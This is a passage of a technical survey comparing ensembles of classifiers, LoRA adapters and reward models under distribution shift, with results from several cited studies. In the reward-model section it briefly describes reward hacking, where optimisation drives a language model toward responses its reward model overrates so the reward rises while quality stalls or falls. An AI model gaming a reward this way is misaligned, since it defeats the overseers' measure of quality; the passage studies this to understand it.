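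In their experiments they averaged probabilities instead, because this worked a bit more reliably under shift.

They tested the method on eleven natural shifts, such as classifying land in Africa after training on other continents. None of the eleven involves text. They are all image tasks except one, which uses satellite measurements over time. Text appears only in a separate group of three shifts, where the shortcut reverses. These are the accuracies on shifted data:

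| | Standard model | Robust model | Average without calibration | Average after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven natural shifts (no text) | 65.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Three reversed shortcuts (two are text) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 71.8% | about 75% |

(Kumar and colleagues publish three of the averages in the top row. The other figures follow from their remaining results.)

On the datasets with natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble was also the most accurate on familiar data, with 90.3%, against 88.7% for the standard model and 86.8% for the robust one. Calibration added only about one point under shift, and more than half of that came from a single dataset, in which models trained on sketches had to classify photographs. Most of the improvement over the standard model came from including a robust model. On six datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that the mixed pair had nearly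 the same accuracy under shift as two robust models (76.5% against 76.2%) but was more accurate on familiar data (91.8% against 89.7%).

The text results are less encouraging. In the MNLI experiment, words such as "never" and "nobody" usually signal a contradiction in the training data, and the test measures accuracy on the group of sentence pairs where this shortcut causes the most errors. The CivilComments experiment has the same design, but the shortcut is mentions of Christians, which occur mostly in harmless comments in the training data. The robust models were trained with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which gives more weight to examples where the shortcut fails.

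| Accuracy in the worst group | Standard model | Robust model | Average without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.5% | 77.4% | 72.4% |
| CivilComments | 56.8% | 84.2% | 76.0% |

Calibrating the models before combining them did not raise the ensemble's worst-group accuracy to the robust model's on either dataset. The robust model alone is the better choice for a developer who cares only about the worst group. The ensemble makes sense as a compromise, since its accuracy on all of the familiar CivilComments data was 91.4%, compared with 86.3% for the robust model. It also gained far more over the standard model than seed ensembles did on CivilComments, where averaging models trained with different seeds changed worst-group accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

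A temperature fitted to in-distribution data can't fix the problem caused by shortcuts that reverse under shift. On the shifted CivilComments data, both calibrated models had a mean confidence of about 80%, but one was right 57% of the time and the other 84%. Because their mean confidence was about equal, the probabilities gave no basis for weighting the more accurate model more heavily in the average.

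Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing the two models' weights to maximise accuracy on held-out familiar data. Across all fourteen datasets, this gave 72.1% accuracy under shift, compared with 73.1% for equal weights without calibration and 74.7% with it. On CivilComments, when they combined raw scores, the tuned weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 60.3%. The standard model received most of the weight because it was better on familiar comments, but it was much worse than the other model after the shift.

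### Weights for eight prompted language models

Ensemble weights can also take possible shifts into account. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, November 2026) proposes such a method, RSE, and tests it on eight language models from six developers, with roughly 4 to 24 billion parameters each. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models. They gave each one a prompt that listed the labels as lettered options, then converted its probabilities for the possible answers into a prediction. They used the training data only to set one ensemble weight per model.

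The method looks for weights that hold up if the mix of labels changes. Let R(w, q) be the ensemble's expected Brier score with weights w when the labels occur in proportions q, and let D(q, q₀) measure how far q is from the training proportions q₀ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The developer sets a target score τ. The fragility of the weights is the smallest κ for which

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ × D(q, q₀) for every possible q

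A low κ means that the score gets worse only slowly as the label mix moves away from the training data. To find weights with a low κ, the algorithm repeats three steps until the weights stop changing:

1. Compute the Brier score rⱼ for each label j, and κ, with the current weights.
2. Make the labels with bad scores more common, by multiplying each label's share by exp(rⱼ/κ) and rescaling the shares to sum to one.
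3. Find the weights that give the best Brier score for this harder mix, without moving too far from the current ones.

Suppose two labels are equally common and have Brier scores of 0.3 and 0.9. With κ = 0.5, the second step raises the harder label's share from 50% to 77%, so the third step favours models that recognise it well.

SST-5 asks for the sentiment of a film review on a five-point scale, and TREC is the question-sorting task that Kim and colleagues used. Cetinkaya and colleagues made the hardest label more and more common in the test data until no other label was left. Their comparisons include weights fitted to the training mix and weights chosen by group DRO for the worst label:

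| Accuracy | SST-5, usual mix | SST-5, hardest label only | TREC, usual mix | TREC, hardest label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Weights fitted to the training mix | 52.9% | 28.3% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| Group DRO weights | 50.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% | 69.9% |
| RSE weights | 48.0% | 36.3% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| Best member in each column | 52.9% | 35.3% | 77.2% | 70.0% |

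Equal weights worked well with the usual label mix. On TREC they gave 77.6% accuracy, seven points more than the average member and slightly more than the best one. Several members were much weaker than the best, so their errors must have differed a lot. Under the most severe shift, equal weights scored 8 to 10 points below the best member. On SST-5 they also scored below the average member, which got 26.2% of the reviews right. Members that are mostly wrong can outvote the few that are right, and the competence condition excludes such cases.

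However, the best member is known only after the shift. On SST-5, Mistral-Small-24B was the most accurate model with the usual mix of labels (52.9%) but got only 26.9% right on the hardest label. The best model on that label was Mistral-7B, which was the worst of the eight with the usual mix (39.4%). Picking a single model based on familiar data would have done little better under the full shift than weighting the models equally.

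RSE had the highest accuracy on the hardest labels, but on SST-5's usual mix of labels it was almost five points below the ensemble with weights fitted to the training data. It also barely improved on one of its members, GPT-OSS-20B, which alone scored 48.8% on the usual mix and 35.2% on the hardest label, compared with RSE's 48.0% and 36.3%. Averaged over all eleven levels of shift, RSE was ahead by only 0.4 points on SST-5. Its gain on TREC was more convincing, at 2.8 points over the best member.

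The comparison between methods may also favour RSE, because Cetinkaya and colleagues chose its target τ separately for each dataset but left the competing methods at fixed settings. On SST-5, RSE overtook group DRO under the full shift only when τ was above about 0.75. Once τ was set, the results did not depend much on the pool of models. Adding three weak models or four near-copies of the best one left the average accuracy on TREC at 74.1%.

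For the eight prompted models, weights fitted to familiar data did better than equal weights, even under shift, but in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues they did worse. This is probably because none of the prompted models had been trained on the task, so their accuracy on familiar data reflected general ability, while the standard models in the Kumar experiments relied partly on a shortcut that failed under shift.

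The gains were smaller on the two datasets with natural shifts. On HuffPost, where the models assign headlines to news categories, Cetinkaya and colleagues set the weights on headlines from 2012–2015 and tested on 2016–2018. RSE was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best member and 78.1% for weights fitted to the earlier years. The shift over time seems to have had little effect on accuracy, which was highest in 2018, the year furthest from the data used to set the weights. On CivilComments, RSE scored 72.1% overall and 59.7% for the identity where it did worst. The best members on these two measures scored 71.6% and 58.6%, and weights fitted to the training data scored 70.1% and 56.8%. Cetinkaya and colleagues do not report results for equal weights on either dataset, or calibration errors for any of the four datasets.

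The ensemble of eight prompted models was far less accurate on CivilComments than Koh and colleagues' single fine-tuned DistilBERT, which classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly. Fine-tuning the eight models would probably make them much more accurate, but they might then disagree less, because they would all be trained on the same labelled comments.

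## Question answering and the sources of randomness among members

Averaging has helped on question answering even when all the members started from the same checkpoint. The best evidence comes from adapters trained for many passes over small sets of questions. This training made the members differ but also made each of them badly overconfident. Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about which random choices in fine-tuning make members differ.

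### A 2019 competition on passage questions

In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. It scores each token separately as the start and as the end of the answer, so an ensemble can add up its members' scores. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained on six extractive datasets and were tested on twelve others, including questions about biomedical abstracts, film plots and transcribed lectures. The measure was F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted and correct answers share some words.

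Baidu's winning system combined models from two different checkpoints, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. It scored 72.5 on the new datasets, while the runner-up, a single XLNet from Apple, scored 70.8. Baidu's lead was about the same on familiar data (84.1 against 82.3), so its ensemble doesn't seem to have been especially robust. The two teams also prepared their training data differently, so the 1.7-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A team from Fuji Xerox averaged three BERT models that differed only in their seeds and scored 66.1, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT, but it had also changed the architecture and the training tasks.

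Fisch and colleagues call the gains from ensembling modest and give no separate figures for them. The choice of pretrained model mattered more, since the three best systems all used XLNet. The competition scored systems by F1, which does not measure confidence, so its results provide no evidence about calibration.

### Five adapters on one language model

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, built ensembles from a much larger model, LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion weights. One copy takes up 25 GB, so keeping five fully fine-tuned copies in memory is often impractical. They therefore trained only LoRA adapters. For each adapted weight matrix, member m uses

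W_m = W* + α × B_m × A_m

Here W* is the frozen pretrained matrix, which all members share, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A_m has eight rows and B_m has eight columns, so their product has few free parameters. Each member has about 6 million trainable weights, or 0.05% of the model, and its adapter takes up 30 MB on disk and loads in a tenth of a second.

A_m starts at random values but B_m starts at zero, so their product is zero and every member initially makes the same predictions as LLaMA. The members also have no new output layer. They answer a multiple-choice question by assigning probabilities to the option letters, which are then rescaled to sum to one. Members can therefore diverge only through the random initial values in A_m and the order of the training questions.

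They trained each adapter for 20 passes over the data and averaged the probabilities of five. The six datasets cover everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), school science (OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets) and two parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. These are the ensemble's results on new questions from the same sources, apparently without extra regularisation:

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
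|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 4.04 | 0.40 |

Wang and colleagues report single-adapter results only in graphs. In most of their comparisons, the ensemble was both more accurate and better calibrated than its average member, and they describe the improvements as considerable. Monte Carlo dropout with five predictions barely improved on a single adapter. Ensembles that fine-tuned only the last layer were far less accurate, scoring 52% on CommonsenseQA and 48% on OpenBookQA.

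But the ensemble was still badly calibrated on the smallest datasets. On MMLU science and mathematics, its ECE of 0.40 and accuracy of 41% imply a mean confidence of about 81%, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. On the last three datasets, its log loss was worse than the 1.39 that a model would get by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

The log loss also shows how many errors the members shared. The ensemble gives each answer at least a fifth of the highest probability that any of its five members gives it, so its log loss on a question exceeds the best member's by at most log 5, or 1.61. Even choosing the best member separately for each science and mathematics question would therefore leave a log loss of at least 4.04 − 1.61 = 2.43. All five members must have given the correct answer very little probability on many of the same questions, and averaging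 their probabilities in a different way could not correct that.

### How regularisation removes the gain

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the adapters from overfitting:

- KL regularisation adds a penalty for predictions that move away from those of the pretrained model.
- Early stopping ends training after one, two or three passes instead of 20.
- Strong weight decay shrinks B at every step. At the highest setting each step removed 5% of its value, compared with 0.00005% at the default setting.

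Each of these usually improved calibration, but stronger regularisation often reduced accuracy. Strong KL regularisation and early stopping could also eliminate the benefit of averaging. The KL penalty pulls every member's predictions towards LLaMA's, so a strong enough penalty makes them all similar. With early stopping, the members start with identical predictions and have little time to diverge. In both cases, the average is close to each member's own prediction.

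Weight decay reduced the gain least. Wang and colleagues suspect that small changes to the weights can still alter predictions in different ways, and that 20 passes gave the members enough time to diverge. Weight decay also prevented the extreme log losses on MMLU, which averaging alone did not. Combining weight decay with averaging gave the lowest log losses.

This fits the earlier suspicion that text ensembles failed on product reviews and toxic comments because fine-tuning had changed the members too little. But long training on a few hundred questions makes each member overconfident as well as making the members differ, so part of the ensemble's gain comes from reducing that overconfidence. A fairer test compares the ensemble with the best-regularised single adapter instead of an overfitted one. Averaging still helped at moderate levels of regularisation, so reducing the overconfidence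 caused by long training doesn't explain the whole gain.

Adding more members changed this little. Wang and colleagues trained 20 adapters on the same data and drew ensembles of different sizes from them. Every measure improved as the ensembles grew, but by less and less, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. By that formula, 5 members should get 80% of the largest possible reduction in the Brier score and 20 members should get 95%, so four times the compute increases the gain by about a fifth.

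### Ten adapters or one temperature

More recent work gives exact figures for single adapters. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared ways of estimating uncertainty with LoRA adapters on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. They trained every adapter for 5,000 steps of four questions each, whatever the size of the dataset. An adapter therefore saw each question about 18 times on ARC-Challenge, nine times on ARC-Easy and four times on OpenBookQA. Their ensembles averaged ten adapters. The test questions again came from the training source:

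| Model and dataset | Accuracy, one → ten | ECE, one → ten | ECE, one with temperature scaling | Log loss, one → ten | Log loss, one with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 60.1% → 62.3% | 0.363 → 0.245 | 0.084 | 3.96 → 2.53 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 billion, ARC-Easy | 80.7% → 81.7% | 0.168 → 0.118 | 0.044 | 1.42 → 1.04 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 billion, OpenBookQA | 69.5% → 71.2% | 0.209 → 0.175 | 0.056 | 1.21 → 1.06 | 0.78 |
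| 1.7 billion, ARC-Challenge | 78.0% → 78.9% | 0.200 → 0.147 | 0.064 | 1.97 → 1.42 | 0.66 |
| 1.7 billion, ARC-Easy | 90.5% → 90.9% | 0.084 → 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.83 → 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1.7 billion, OpenBookQA | 81.9% → 81.5% | 0.105 → 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.51 |

Averaging cut log loss by more than a quarter on both ARC datasets but by only 12% and 3% on OpenBookQA, where each adapter had seen the questions four times. One would expect this pattern if members diverge by overfitting, but OpenBookQA also has more training questions, and either could be the cause. In a separate test on Winogrande, where the model decides which of two people a sentence refers to, Samplawski and colleagues raised the number of training questions from 160 to 10,234. Methods that average several predictions had an advantage with little data, but all methods converged as the data increased.

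Temperature scaling on a single adapter left a quarter to a half of the ensemble's calibration error on every row. On ARC-Challenge with the smaller model, ten adapters removed about a third of the log loss, while temperature scaling removed almost three quarters. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect held-out data and fit a temperature. The ensemble was a point or two more accurate but used ten times the compute for each answer, and most of the accuracy gain disappeared with the larger model.

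### Questions from another source

Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of test under distribution shift. In the first, they trained adapters on CommonsenseQA and tested them on MMLU. With these adapters, LLaMA lost some of its ability to answer exam questions. Averaging did not restore that ability, but it lowered log loss and ECE. In the second, they trained on one part of MMLU and tested on other subjects, and averaging improved both accuracy and calibration.

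Wang and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. When the unfamiliar questions came from other MMLU subjects, it did no better than chance, with or without averaging. They offer a harmless explanation. Accuracy on the other subjects rose during fine-tuning, so the models may have been able to generalise to these questions. If so, the shift between subjects is not severe, and the result is little evidence of how an ensemble would perform under a severe shift.

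Many later papers on adapters use a test from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). It trains on OpenBookQA, then tests on the two ARC datasets as a small shift and on MMLU subjects as a large one. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the following accuracies on this test for one adapter, for a checkpoint ensemble (which averages snapshots from a single training run) and for temperature scaling:

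| Test questions | One adapter | Checkpoint ensemble | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 77.7% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 77.4% | 76.7% |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 41.1% | 43.5% |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.7% | 37.4% |
| Health | 48.3% | 48.2% | 47.7% |

The checkpoint ensemble gained nothing under shift. Its apparent loss of 2.5 points in engineering is weak evidence of a real loss, because temperature scaling (last column) shows a gain of three points there, even though it can't change a model's answers. That gain must come from different runs or from numerical error.

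Snapshots of one run share their starting weights and most of their training, so they are a weak substitute for separately trained members. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, report that in earlier studies, ensembles of separately trained adapters improved uncertainty estimates only marginally over ordinary fine-tuning. The shifted chemistry and physics tests are also small, with about a hundred questions each, so a single answer changes accuracy by about one point.

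Samplawski and colleagues argue in the 2026 benchmark that moving from OpenBookQA to ARC or MMLU is a poor test of robustness, because the answers depend mostly on what the base model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning adds little. For one of their models, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Adapters on one frozen model draw on the same knowledge, so they will tend to lack the same facts, which averaging can't supply.

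They propose other shifts, including one in which the model works out the output of a logic circuit. They trained some adapters on circuit diagrams and tested them on the same kind of problem written as formulas, and did the reverse with others. With every method they tried, including ensembles, the adapters trained on diagrams did well on formulas, but those trained on formulas did not do well on diagrams, and averaging did not make up for a skill that none of the members had learned.

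Methods designed for calibration also fail under severe shifts. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, a Bayesian adapter method, on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. C-LoRA had an ECE of 6.5% on OpenBookQA and 5.6% to 7.1% on the ARC datasets, but 26.5% in chemistry and 30.3% in physics.

### Do adapters differ more than fully fine-tuned models?

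Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, found that 16 LoRA members differed more from one another than 16 fully fine-tuned models from the same checkpoint did, even though an adapter changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. They tested mainly on images, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, and HAM10000, a set of close-up images of skin lesions.

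| | Accuracy, one → 16 | ECE, one → 16 | Brier score, one → 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all weights | 76.6% → 79.8% | 0.145 → 0.100 | 0.370 → 0.284 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 79.6% → 82.5% | 0.014 → 0.035 | 0.286 → 0.253 |
| HAM10000, all weights | 84.1% → 85.8% | 0.139 → 0.105 | 0.291 → 0.218 |
| HAM10000, LoRA | 83.2% → 88.0% | 0.085 → 0.037 | 0.256 → 0.175 |

On the skin images, LoRA members predicted different labels from one another more often than fully fine-tuned members did. Mühlematter and colleagues traced this to the weights. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, so its members stayed alike, while LoRA introduced strong new directions that were almost unrelated from one member to another.

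The Brier scores suggest that this does not hold on every dataset. The ensemble's gain over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions, so it measures their diversity. If the single models in the table are typical members, LoRA members varied more than fully fine-tuned ones on the skin images (0.081 versus 0.073), which agrees with Mühlematter and colleagues, but much less on CIFAR-100 (0.033 versus 0.086). Overconfident members inflate this measure because their disagreements are more extreme. The LoRA ensemble did better on CIFAR-100 mainly because its individual members were better.

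The single LoRA model was also so well calibrated on CIFAR-100 that averaging raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.035. The ensemble was underconfident, as expected from Rahaman and Thiery's argument, and temperature scaling corrected most of this.

On distorted CIFAR images, the LoRA ensemble remained more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives as distortion increased. Mühlematter and colleagues ran only one text experiment, which used BERT on film reviews without a distribution shift, and the fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate in it. The practical argument for LoRA is stronger than the argument based on diversity. On CIFAR-100, its 16 members needed about a fourteenth of the parameters and a ninth of the memory, although each input still had to pass through the network once per member.

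### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Disagreement among members may also help estimate accuracy under shift. A developer with unlabelled questions from a new source can't measure accuracy on them, but can count how often two models give the same answer. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether such counts can predict a fine-tuned model's accuracy.

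The method goes back to two regularities in networks trained from scratch. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall on a straight line. Baek and colleagues noticed in 2022 that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of models falls on the same line. Both relations hold after a transformation Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a normal curve:

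Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so we can find a and b from the second equation and use them in the first to estimate accuracy. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of familiar questions and 69% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 93% and 84%. Fitting the second equation to these pairs gives a = 1 and b = −0.5. By the first equation, a model that is right on 80% of familiar questions should be right on about 63% of new ones.

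The estimate fails if the models are too alike. If pairs agreed on 95% of familiar questions and 93% of new ones, b would be about −0.17 (with a again equal to 1), and the same model's estimated accuracy would be 75%. Near copies still agree when they are wrong, so the shift looks milder than it is. The estimate works only if agreement falls along with accuracy under shift, and fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint might prevent that.

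The researchers tested this on passage questions from SQuAD, which crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created the shifted questions for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by repeating the original procedure with text from other sources. They changed only the source, so differences in how people wrote the questions can't explain the results. Across more than a hundred models, F1 fell on average by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. When Miller and colleagues answered the questions themselves, their scores fell by at most three points.

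The agreement study fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, and changed one source of randomness at a time. Models differed in the starting weights of the output layer, in the order of the training data, or in which random tenth of the data they saw. The table shows by what percentage the estimated scores missed the true ones on average, including a test on distorted photographs:

| What differed between models | SQuAD → Amazon | SQuAD → Reddit | MNLI → SNLI | CIFAR-10 → distorted images |
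|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's starting weights | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% | 14.6% |
| Order of the data | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% | 37.0% |
| Subset of the data | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% | 35.9% |

Random output layers gave the best estimates in all four tests. With data order or data subsets as the source of randomness, the models kept agreeing with each other on shifted data. The advantage of random output layers varied. With BERT on SQuAD, their errors were close to those for data order (14.7% against 16.6% on Amazon, 8.6% against 9.2% on Reddit). When the researchers froze GPT-2 and trained only its output layer on MNLI, data subsets did slightly better than random output layers, with errors of 5.3% and 5.9%.

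Using models with different checkpoints also worked. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama fell on the same line, even though their pretraining data differed. With a pool that mixed base models and random output layers, agreement between models detected the drop in accuracy on the Amazon questions much better than the models' own confidence did. Estimates based on agreement missed the true score by only 3.6%. A simpler method, which takes a model's mean confidence as its estimated accuracy, missed by 35%, even using the better of the results with and without temperature scaling. Models showed the same kind of calibration failure on tweets and HellaSWAG.

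The linear trend does not hold under every shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, one version of the method was off by 66%. A developer can often notice the problem because the agreement points no longer fit a line well, but the paper gives no guarantee that this warning sign will appear.

### Starting weights against data order

Wang and colleagues also separated the sources of randomness, using CommonsenseQA, and their result looks like the reverse. They varied only the adapter weights between members in some ensembles and only the data order in others. Either source alone was enough for averaging to help, but data order contributed more, at least with regularisation.

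One reason is that the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured how much averaging improved predictions on familiar questions. The agreement study tested whether agreement and accuracy fall together when the data shift, without averaging any predictions. A set of models can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, two models that disagree on 10% of both familiar and new questions can still improve when averaged, but their constant agreement would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

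"Starting weights" also means something different in each study. A new output layer with random weights gives each model different predictions before training begins. Wang and colleagues added no output layer and started B at zero, so their members all began with LLaMA's predictions. The first training step changes only B, because A has no effect on the output until B is nonzero. The random values in A still affect how an adapter responds to the data.

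The amount of training probably matters as well. For SQuAD, the agreement study trained GPT-2 for at most 20 passes, or about 54,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0000002. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so no weight could move much further than 0.01. Output layers in such models typically start with random weights of around 0.02, so much of the random start would survive training. When only the data order changes, such small steps leave the models little room to diverge. On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues took about 5,500 steps with a learning rate 250 times as high, so a weight could move up to 0.27, far enough to overwrite the random starting values in A and to let differences in data order build up.

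A further experiment in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* supports this reading. The researchers trained GPT-2 with LoRA to write out its answers, which needs no new output layer, and randomised the adapter weights instead. Its learning rate was 500 times as high as in the main SQuAD experiment. Now all three sources of randomness worked:

| What differed between models | Amazon | Reddit | *New York Times* | New Wikipedia articles |
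|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter's starting weights | 13.9% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Order of the data | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Subset of the data (half) | 16.4% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The researchers attribute this to the nature of the task, since a model that can write any word has many more ways to differ. The larger training steps could also be the cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. They say that the source of randomness matters less the further the weights move from the checkpoint, and that networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes showed the pattern whichever source varied. Dodge and colleagues found that starting weights and data order contributed about equally to BERT's results, which falls between these extremes.

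Wang and colleagues recommend varying both sources of randomness, which adds no training compute. For lightly fine-tuned models with a new output layer, the most important source to vary is that layer's random initialization. It is still unclear how much each source alone contributes to the gain from averaging on shifted questions, because Wang and colleagues tested the sources separately only on questions from the training distribution.

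## Reward models trained on human preferences

Reward models provide the most direct test so far of whether a shared checkpoint weakens an ensemble. They score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores to improve the language model. A team at Google pretrained the same network five times and fine-tuned each copy five times to vary the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that shared a checkpoint, but neither kind removed errors that all its members made.

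### From preferences to scores

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. To get training data, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.80. Fine-tuning minimises the log loss of these probabilities. A reward model is therefore a two-label classifier over pairs of responses, so accuracy and ECE apply to it as to any other classifier.

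Developers use the rewards in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's own weights to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(current model, starting model)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

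Both uses shift the data that the reward model has to score. The preference data stay fixed, while optimisation favours responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reward is then too high by about 2.3 on average. Reinforcement learning shifts the data further, because the language model learns to write more responses like the highest-scoring one, until its output looks unlike anything in the preference data. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

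An ensemble might help by averaging out errors that its members don't share. Disagreement among the members might also show which rewards are unreliable.

### Good calibration but weak warnings

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement among ensemble members indicates likely errors. The ensembles consisted of small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, fine-tuned on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. All members started from the same checkpoint, but each had a new, random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with double weight.

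The ensemble's pooled probabilities were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training data. That shift was mild, however, since the largest model agreed with the human labels on 65% of the Reddit comparisons and 66% of the news comparisons.

They then used the ensemble for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that seemed most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most, and another chose the one whose pooled probability was closest to 50%. Neither was significantly better than choosing at random.

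A well-calibrated ensemble can still be useless for active learning. Suppose five members all give summary A a 0.5 probability of winning because readers are divided. On another pair, the members give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 because none of them has learned what readers want. The pooled probability is 0.5 in both cases, and good calibration only requires A to win about half of all such pairs, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Active learning has to distinguish the two cases, because another label teaches little about a pair on which readers are divided. The members' disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove.

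Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members predicts the ensemble's error. They needed the true probability for each pair, which a single human label can't provide, so they trained one model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train fresh ensembles. They then compared the members' variance on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the training data made no significant difference.

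Later work on active learning partly agrees. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble to pick two of the answers for comparison by another language model. Their ensemble members were small output networks on top of one frozen language model. They used the resulting preferences to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model:

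| How the pair was chosen | Language model's gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave no significant advantage for the reward model and was worse than random choice for the language model, much as Gleave and Irving would have expected. The successful method adds a margin for uncertainty to one answer's reward, subtracts one from the other's, and picks the pair with the largest resulting difference. Ensemble uncertainty can therefore be part of a good selection rule, but much of the gain may come from the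 difference in quality between the answers. The last method, which uses no ensemble, did best for the language model but badly for the reward model.

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble failed because its members were all fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained weights, but this also leaves the members too similar for their disagreement to show what they haven't learned. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models instead. Their experiment could not confirm this explanation because it used only one checkpoint. The ensemble may also have failed because choosing examples at random is hard to beat on summaries.

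### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion directly. They used T5, a Google text model, in three sizes: base (220 million weights), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They pretrained each size five times with different seeds, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text that the model read. They then fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

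- preferring better summaries of Reddit posts
- preferring more helpful replies in a dialogue with an assistant
- deciding whether a summary of a news article is factually consistent with the article

The third task used labels for single summaries instead of pairs.

On data similar to their training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The XL models matched the human preference between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For every task and size, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

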